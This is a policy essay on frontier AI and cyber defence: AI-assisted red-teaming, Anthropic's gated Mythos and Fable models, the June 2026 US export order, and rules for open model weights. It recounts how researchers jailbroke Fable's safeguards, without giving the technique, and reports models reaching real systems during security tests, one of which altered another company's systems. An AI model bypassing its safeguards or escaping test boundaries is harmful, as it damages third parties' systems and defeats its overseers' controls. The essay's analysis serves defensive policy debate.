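Organisations have to attack their own systems to find weak points, and expert testers are expensive. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes an NCSC official, Chichester, as saying "We're democratizing pentesting and red teaming." Chichester added that AI was finding security flaws in government that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

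AISI describes a defensive experiment in which a leading model found a configuration mistake that an attacker could exploit only by combining five separate steps. Finding it cost under £150, and the whole project spent less than £1,000 on AI. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the mistake. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also recommends using AI to detect attacks.

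Another reason researchers need open frameworks is that they can inspect them and repeat each other's tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers a public set of simulated networks and argues that open testing helps people notice new attack abilities as they emerge. *Cochise* lets researchers compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

Every command passes through the framework, so it can also limit what an agent does. *Cochise* points out that a framework can record each action and block some of them. It runs the agent on a separate machine from the network under test and keeps the records there too, so the agent can't alter them. Such limits matter to honest testers. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. But anyone who has an open framework's code can remove the limits, so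 they protect against accidents much better than against misuse.

Defenders may also be slower to benefit. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that attackers could use AI more freely, and that attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. One reason may be that mistakes do more harm to defenders. If an agent crashes a server, an attacker can move on to another target, but a hospital may have to cancel operations.

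That weakens the defensive case for fully automatic protection more than the case for testing, where a person can review the agent's findings before changing anything. On balance, keeping security frameworks open seems right while a basic one is so easy to write, because restrictions would mainly burden the people who obey them.

### Fixing the weaknesses instead

Many security specialists think the argument over tools distracts from better protection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that restricting the most advanced models draws attention away from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. It also argues that the framework, the tools and the operator's skill deserve more attention than they get. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* calls effective security controls the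 best line of defence.

The attacks so far support them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns observed up to the summer of 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Britain's NCSC wrote in November that good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. A patch also works regardless of which model, framework or tool the attacker uses.

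Zero Energy is a reason to qualify this view. The network followed many recommended practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra still got in every time. A real security team might have noticed and stopped it, and the public version of the model has safeguards that AISI had switched off. Even so, basic security may protect an organisation well against today's attackers but much less once open models catch up.

The NCSC's December advice reflects that concern. The agency told organisations to take systems off the internet wherever possible, replace old ones they can't patch or monitor, and install patches within hours instead of days. It also said that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

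This work is expensive, and rushing it is risky. Johnson writes that recent outages in the United States appear to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Small organisations with old equipment may not finish the work by 2027. A few months' delay before the strongest models become freely available would help them more than any restriction on frameworks.

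## Gating a hosted model, and the export order of June 2026

Anthropic tried to give defenders a delay of this kind when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to a limited group of companies that run or protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". The hope is that the people who fix software can get ahead of attackers.

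Only a hosted model makes this possible, because Anthropic can choose who gets an account and close it later.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched its next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing companies, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else. The underlying model is the same in both. They differ in the filters around it and in who may use it. Anthropic's launch announcement describes several safeguards on Fable:

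1. Classifiers check requests and answers for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation.
2. If they find any, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.
3. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

Storing traffic helps against tactics like those of the 2025 espionage group, which split its work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic can also retrain a classifier within days or withdraw the model, and it did both in June 2026.

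The owner of a hosted model can vary the filters by subject as well as by customer. Anthropic planned a version of Fable for approved biologists, with the biology filters off and the security filters on. In Wassenaar terms, the filters resemble the 2013 definition of intrusion software, because both depend on technical content. The access programmes are closer to the later exemptions, which depend on the customer and the purpose of the work.

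OpenAI has used vetting too. In late June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as vetted partners. This gate was broader than Anthropic's because everyone else had to wait for the whole model, even for uses unrelated to security.

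### How big the jump was

Restricting Mythos made sense only if it was much better at hacking than models anyone could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into an index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that the Glasswing companies received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general release, was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

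Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is harder to interpret. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

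Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, while its advantage in finding them may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Ideally, then, a filter would block exploitation and let everyone use the model to find and fix flaws, but the events of June showed how hard that is to do.

### Eighteen days in June

Within three days of the launch, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

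Accounts of what followed conflict. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* complained that the company had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

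At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

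Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Over the following two weeks, security specialists published an open letter, the company met daily with officials, and four members of Congress from both parties sent a list of questions. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), the members asked whether other public models could do the same things and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

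On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, these partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

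Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented a customer suing over the order, sets out the terms. Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or offer the company a hearing.

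Anthropic also trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

### Is access an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one relied on two powers:

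- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

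The fear behind the second power was reasonable, because foreign intelligence services would like a model that writes exploits. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' abilities gave the finding some factual basis. But the power concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner, so a British hospital needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian spy agency.

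On the first power, the four members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

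Both powers also depend on the assumption that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. For 17 years BIS had told cloud companies something close to the opposite. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing power over the Internet was not in itself subject to the export regulations. In a second opinion, in January 2011, it said that foreign technicians did not receive an export of customers' data by maintaining a cloud company's servers. A third opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) dealt with customers who used a program in the cloud without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), the result for software companies was that giving someone access to controlled software only on a server does not export the software to that person.

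Fable's users typed requests and got answers, but never received the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology.

The government's best reply is probably that access gives away part of the model if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not count showing a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Distillation is also slow and indirect, and Anthropic had a classifier to detect it.

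Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might want to control: a model's weights, its individual answers, and all access to it. The weights fit export law best, and a short-lived rule of January 2025 controlled them, but a hosted model's users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Individual answers might also qualify if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Know-how for developing intrusion software, which has an entry in Wassenaar, could be an example. But the letter named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer, which left only the weakest theory, that all access is an export.

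Critics of the order also made a weak argument. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software because Fable was so widely available, but nobody could download Fable. It is hard to argue both that using a model transfers nothing to the user and that letting the public use it amounts to publishing it.

The government was nevertheless dealing with a real gap in the law, the one SIPRI's researchers had raised about hosted spyware. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items already covered by the export regulations. Many in Congress apparently thought BIS did not yet have that power.

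No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended in much the same way, because the government relaxed its rules before a court could settle the main point. Anthropic won a ruling in August in a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticism by labelling it a supply chain risk.

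### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

The argument over the evidence was a technical one about what Amazon's researchers had shown. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, read their report at Anthropic's request. She argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, that the report described ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at defence.

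Her reasoning is easy to follow without the report's details. Developers have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A good test of the repair has to show that the earlier failure no longer happens, so it contains much of what an attacker would want to know about the unrepaired version. British officials had met the same difficulty in 2015, when they tried to distinguish harmless demonstrations of an exploit from dangerous ones.

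Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the one demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If that is right, the report did not show anyone reaching the abilities that made Mythos special. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter said much the same.

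The strongest version of the officials' case starts with Anthropic's own statement that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Only those safeguards separated hundreds of millions of users from that model, and an experienced technology company had bypassed some of them within days. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A narrow bypass is a reason to look for a broad one before leaving the model on sale, even though it does not prove that a broad one exists. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a broad bypass in brief testing before the launch.

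Waiting also risked harm that officials could not undo. If someone had used Fable to break into important systems over the weekend, withdrawing it on Monday would not have helped the victims. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This was an argument for a head start, which Anthropic had also made for Glasswing. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a telephone call.

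Some critics accepted part of this. AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards, agreed in *On Fable and Export Controls* that determined attackers can get round such safeguards and that their long-term protection is limited. The order covered only Anthropic's models, but AI Village objected that these limits apply to every model's safeguards, so a rule requiring perfect resistance would stop all models.

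The critics overstated their case in one respect. They wrote in their open letter that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports. Epoch AI's findings roughly support this for finding flaws, but they show Mythos with a clear lead over GPT-5.5 in exploiting them. Moussouris's argument is stronger because it concerns repair. Finding and fixing a flaw do seem to be one skill, but turning the flaw into a reliable attack takes further skill, which is where Mythos stood out. A filter can target this further step, though deciding which tests and demonstrations to block between repair and attack will always involve guesswork.

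On the public evidence, the worldwide order was disproportionate. Pausing Fable's security functions while the government's testers at CAISI examined the report would have addressed the officials' main worry without affecting translators and accountants. The government may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish. But it lifted the order after 18 days in return for a better classifier and some promises, which suggests that Anthropic could fix the problem.

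### What the filters stop, and whom they slow down

Anthropic's own tests of the gate are encouraging. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques and got no help with single harmful requests. Outsiders hoping for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards and found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

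The filters achieve this by blocking a lot of harmless work. Anthropic sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Its classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. A bypass that only unblocks requests in the margin gives an attacker little help, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique is of this kind. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and the new classifier in June enlarged it again.

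At launch, the filters intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters catch 99 per cent of those. In a million sessions, up to 50,000 would fall back to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and 99 of them would be malicious. That is up to about 500 interrupted sessions for every malicious one caught. This may be justified when an attacker could have damaged a power grid, especially since honest users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. But the interruptions fall mainly on security staff and biologists, whose normal work looks most like misuse.

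In July Moussouris complained, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that the new filters were downgrading routine coding and debugging, and that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. Her comparison with the export-grade encryption of the 1990s is a fair warning, since most users got the weak version while the strong one was reserved for a favoured few. The comparison is less apt on how quickly the restrictions can be undone, because a company can loosen a classifier on its own servers overnight, while the weak ciphers stayed in other people's software for 15 years.

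Vetting customers also has limits. It worked in June for a short list of organisations that the government already knew, but it failed at the scale of a consumer product, where Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. The illegal resellers behind some of that autumn's attacks weaken vetting further by giving unvetted people access through an approved account.

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The last two criteria are close to A and P in the opening section's cost model. The first measures marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on it, and an agreed scale might have given officials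 a reason to choose a milder response than a worldwide shutdown.

### The value of a head start

The Glasswing companies had been using Mythos-class models for about seven months when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Their lead may have lasted longer in exploit development, which AISI's comparison did not cover and where Mythos had made its largest advance. But Anthropic cannot keep this level of ability scarce for much longer by restricting access to its own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading.

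Defenders can still benefit from the gate after it has stopped working, because the flaws they have repaired stay repaired. Suppose that each month Glasswing companies fix a fifth of the remaining flaws that such a model can find. If attackers got an equally good open model after seven months, about 21 per cent of the flaws would be left, compared with 41 per cent if they got it after four.

At the same invented rate, losing 18 days of the seven months would leave 24 per cent of the flaws instead of 21 per cent. The Glasswing companies probably lost less than this. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the companies could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker. Ordinary developers who had begun to rely on Fable lost more, because their best alternative from Anthropic was Opus 4.8.

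This arithmetic leaves out patch installation. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install the fix. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A surge of patches may therefore make organizations that install them quickly, such as a bank, safer but leave slower ones, such as a hospital, more exposed for a while. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs come first. Moussouris questioned whether it would fix the gaps in that process.

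A head start also helps only the people who get it. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because Glasswing had begun with American participants only. The June order then cut off allies without warning. A senior EU official called it "another wake-up call" for Europe, and Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, expects it to strengthen efforts in some 46 countries to build their own AI systems. For a government that no longer trusts American access, an open model is the quickest substitute. Shutting friendly countries out of a hosted model could increase demand for open models, which gating can't control.

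Criminals attack small and foreign organisations as readily as large American companies, so the developer should add trusted users as fast as it can check them. Once a free model can do a task as well as Fable, Anthropic should also loosen its filters on that task and keep the strict ones for what only its newest models can do. Blocking the task after that point stops only people who would not bother to switch models. That group may include some careless criminals, but it also includes many overworked security staff.

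## Rules for uses, rules for models and the exemption for published weights

Anthropic's filters have to predict what someone will do with an answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any model can do this well. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) they give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of the email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model never sees the linked page or attached file that makes it dangerous. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the context is visible, such as in the programs that scan incoming mail.

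Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a similar argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for the bomb, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting, among other things, that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

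One view is that the law should regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, medical diagnosis or breaking into computers. The main argument for regulating models instead is that the developer may be the last person able to refuse a use, since nobody has to approve what users do with the weights once they are public.

### Motors and models

Ng's comparison of AI models to motors works because a motor is a small part of a guided bomb. Someone still has to obtain the explosive and the guidance system and assemble the bomb, and governments control several of those steps. A language model has a similarly limited role in biology. Whatever it tells a user, a DNA supplier can still refuse the order, and the laboratory work is still hard. In hacking, the model increasingly puts the attack together itself, and there may be no later step at which anyone can refuse.

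The phishing example has held up well. The spies who used Claude in 2025 split their operation into tasks that each looked legitimate, and in June 2026 officials and security specialists could not agree whether Fable had been repairing software or helping to attack it. But a model's abilities matter even if it can't judge a user's purpose. In tests on the same target, AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time.

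Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule, and they want companies to test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. That is a reason to examine a model before release, even if most of the defences belong elsewhere.

Rules for uses and rules for models also bind different people. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, so it will mostly follow a rule about hiring. An extortion gang is already breaking the law against hacking, so another rule about uses is unlikely to change what it does. A rule about models binds a small number of companies that regulators can find. But officials have to decide which models are dangerous before anyone has misused them, and a mistake burdens everyone who uses those models for ordinary work.

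Rules about uses therefore seem better suited to harms that identifiable organisations might cause in the course of business. Rules about models are easier to justify when the harm depends on a rare ability and nobody controls a later step.

### Europe adds rules for models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Providers largely defined the intended purpose of their own systems. The Wassenaar phrase "specially designed" raises a similar problem.

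A chatbot that can do all of these things has no single intended purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament pressed for duties on the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted in a joint paper a year later, arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The final Act, which became law in 2024, kept the rules for uses and added a chapter on general-purpose models. Their providers must:

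- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). A provider can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence.

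Developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties on the list, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers also do not qualify for the exemption if they charge for the model or limit its use, for instance to research.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for models, which legislators added late, therefore apply before most of the rules for uses that the Act was originally about.

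Ending the exemption for the most capable models makes sense. Outsiders can inspect a published model, which can replace some of the paperwork, but inspection does not remove a dangerous ability. Enforcing the rules is harder. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. For open models, the useful part of the Act is therefore the testing that a developer does before release.

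### The American rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration took quite a different approach, exempting open models from a new export control on model weights. The control, entry 4E091, was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which dealt mainly with advanced chips. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, ten times Europe's threshold.

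A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Officials would have presumed approval for exports to 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refusal for exports anywhere else. Companies based in the United States or one of those 18 partners could have stored weights in most countries without a licence if they met security conditions, and would not have needed licences for their foreign employees. The rule put no new limits on using a model through an interface, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic later treated as an export.

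The bureau used the number of training operations as a proxy for ability, because models trained with more computing are generally better and developers set a computing budget in advance. The proxy is rough. DeepSeek's published figures imply that its V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of Europe's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model was competitive with the leading models of the time. The bureau accepted that better methods can produce more ability from the same computing, and said it would consider other measures.

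The table applies both laws to two open models from 2024 and a hypothetical closed one, as if the American rule had taken full effect.

| Model | Training operations | EU AI Act | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | About 3 × 10^24 | Below the systemic-risk threshold | Not controlled |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | About 4 × 10^25 | Systemic risk presumed, no open exemption | Not controlled |
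| Invented model, closed | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed | Controlled |
| The same model, published | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed, no open exemption | Not controlled |

The bureau said it left open models out because it knew of none trained above the threshold, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". It mentioned small groups studying AI safety and small companies that had built leading translation programs on open weights.

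Note 1 to the entry excluded any model that counted as "published" under the ordinary export regulations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that this depended on the model's licence terms, since published information has to be free of restrictions on further sharing.

Oddly, the exclusion would have let a developer publish a controlled model's weights to the whole world without a licence, while sending the same weights to one hospital in Brazil would have required a licence that officials expected to refuse. The bureau had justified the presumption of refusal by warning that a terrorist group with a single stolen copy could keep the model's abilities permanently. That argument applies at least as strongly to a model that the group can download.

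### When an open model frees a closed one

Note 2 released closed models from control as open models caught up. The bureau's introduction to the rule described this as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the note itself compared training operations. It exempted every closed model trained with fewer operations than were "needed to train" a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a collection of common benchmarks.

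Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a closed developer with better methods trained a stronger model with only 2 × 10^26. The closed model would remain controlled under the introduction's description because it was more powerful, but it could be exempt under the note because it had used fewer operations. The note did not specify whose methods counted. If the closed developer could have matched the open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, that might be the number "needed", and the stronger model would then be controlled under the note too.

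On either reading, Note 2 wrote the marginal-risk argument into export law. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. The better model could come from anyone, so a Chinese developer could lift an American export control by releasing its weights. Epoch AI, using a measure similar to the note's, estimates that open models lag closed ones in general ability by about four months on average. At that pace, a new closed model would have stayed under export control for roughly four months if officials kept their figures up to date.

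Gomes objects that the exclusion left the control covering only a narrow class of models. That is true, but these were the models most worth stealing, and the security conditions would have made them harder to steal. Still, the rule could protect a given ability only while closed developers kept their lead.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule burdensome and bad for relations with the countries outside the favoured group. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

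### Curbs considered in July, an exemption in August

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 unsettled that policy. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) was sure the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, and reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on open models. Lawfare describes another American idea, an executive order that would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

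The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Adding Moonshot would have made American chips and software harder for the company to get, but would not by itself have stopped an American from downloading Kimi K3. Liability for hosts would have affected users much more, because few of them can run such a large model on their own machines.

Industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July and signed by more than 230 companies and organisations. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia put the letter together, that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and that Anthropic did not sign.

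The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because outsiders can find faults in an open model. They also warn that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. Many signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers.

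The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can repair after the first accident. But once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw it, even if it is then shown to cause harm.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a milder response made up of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) goes further in that direction and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

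The voluntary federal review of advanced models took shape in early August. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open models from American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the exemption seems to cover Chinese models too. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't check whether the exemption lapses for the most capable models, as Europe's does.

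MacCarthy's best example is Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted Meta model that reached the Internet during security testing because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports are accurate, the review would cover 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but exempt 1.2, which Meta couldn't switch off once the weights were released.

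Defenders of the exemption often argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, but their providers can still step in. A better reply is that reviewers can test what a model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss, and can object while the developer still has the only copy.

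### Bills before Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would make reviews of this kind mandatory. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law when they wrote on 4 December.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
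- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent testers, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release could work as well for an open model as for a hosted one, if the law counts publishing the weights as a release. Powers used after release are less useful for open models. The SAFE AI Act includes emergency orders against models that pose what Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls "a serious and immediate danger". A company can obey such an order within minutes if it hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page but can't recall the copies people have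 already downloaded.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Developers cannot do this to copies held by other people, so a literal reading would forbid publishing such a model. California's legislators faced the same problem with SB 1047 and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This allows open release but exempts copies the developer cannot shut down.

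Liability law could discourage open release even if it doesn't refer to it. If someone in another country retrains a published model and the model then attacks a company by mistake, a court would have to decide whether the original developer or the person who retrained it was responsible. A cautious developer might prefer not to publish the weights.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models kept improving at their recent pace, models as capable as today's closed ones would probably be free to download well before the testing began.

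### Are weights speech?

A law that stops Americans from publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The encryption rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

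The fact that nobody reads a model's weights may matter less than it seems. A digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and the law protects it because people can hear what the numbers express. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine a model, repeat experiments on it and criticise it. But a training process set those numbers, and most people who download them want a working tool, much as Judge Nelson said of encryption code in 1999.

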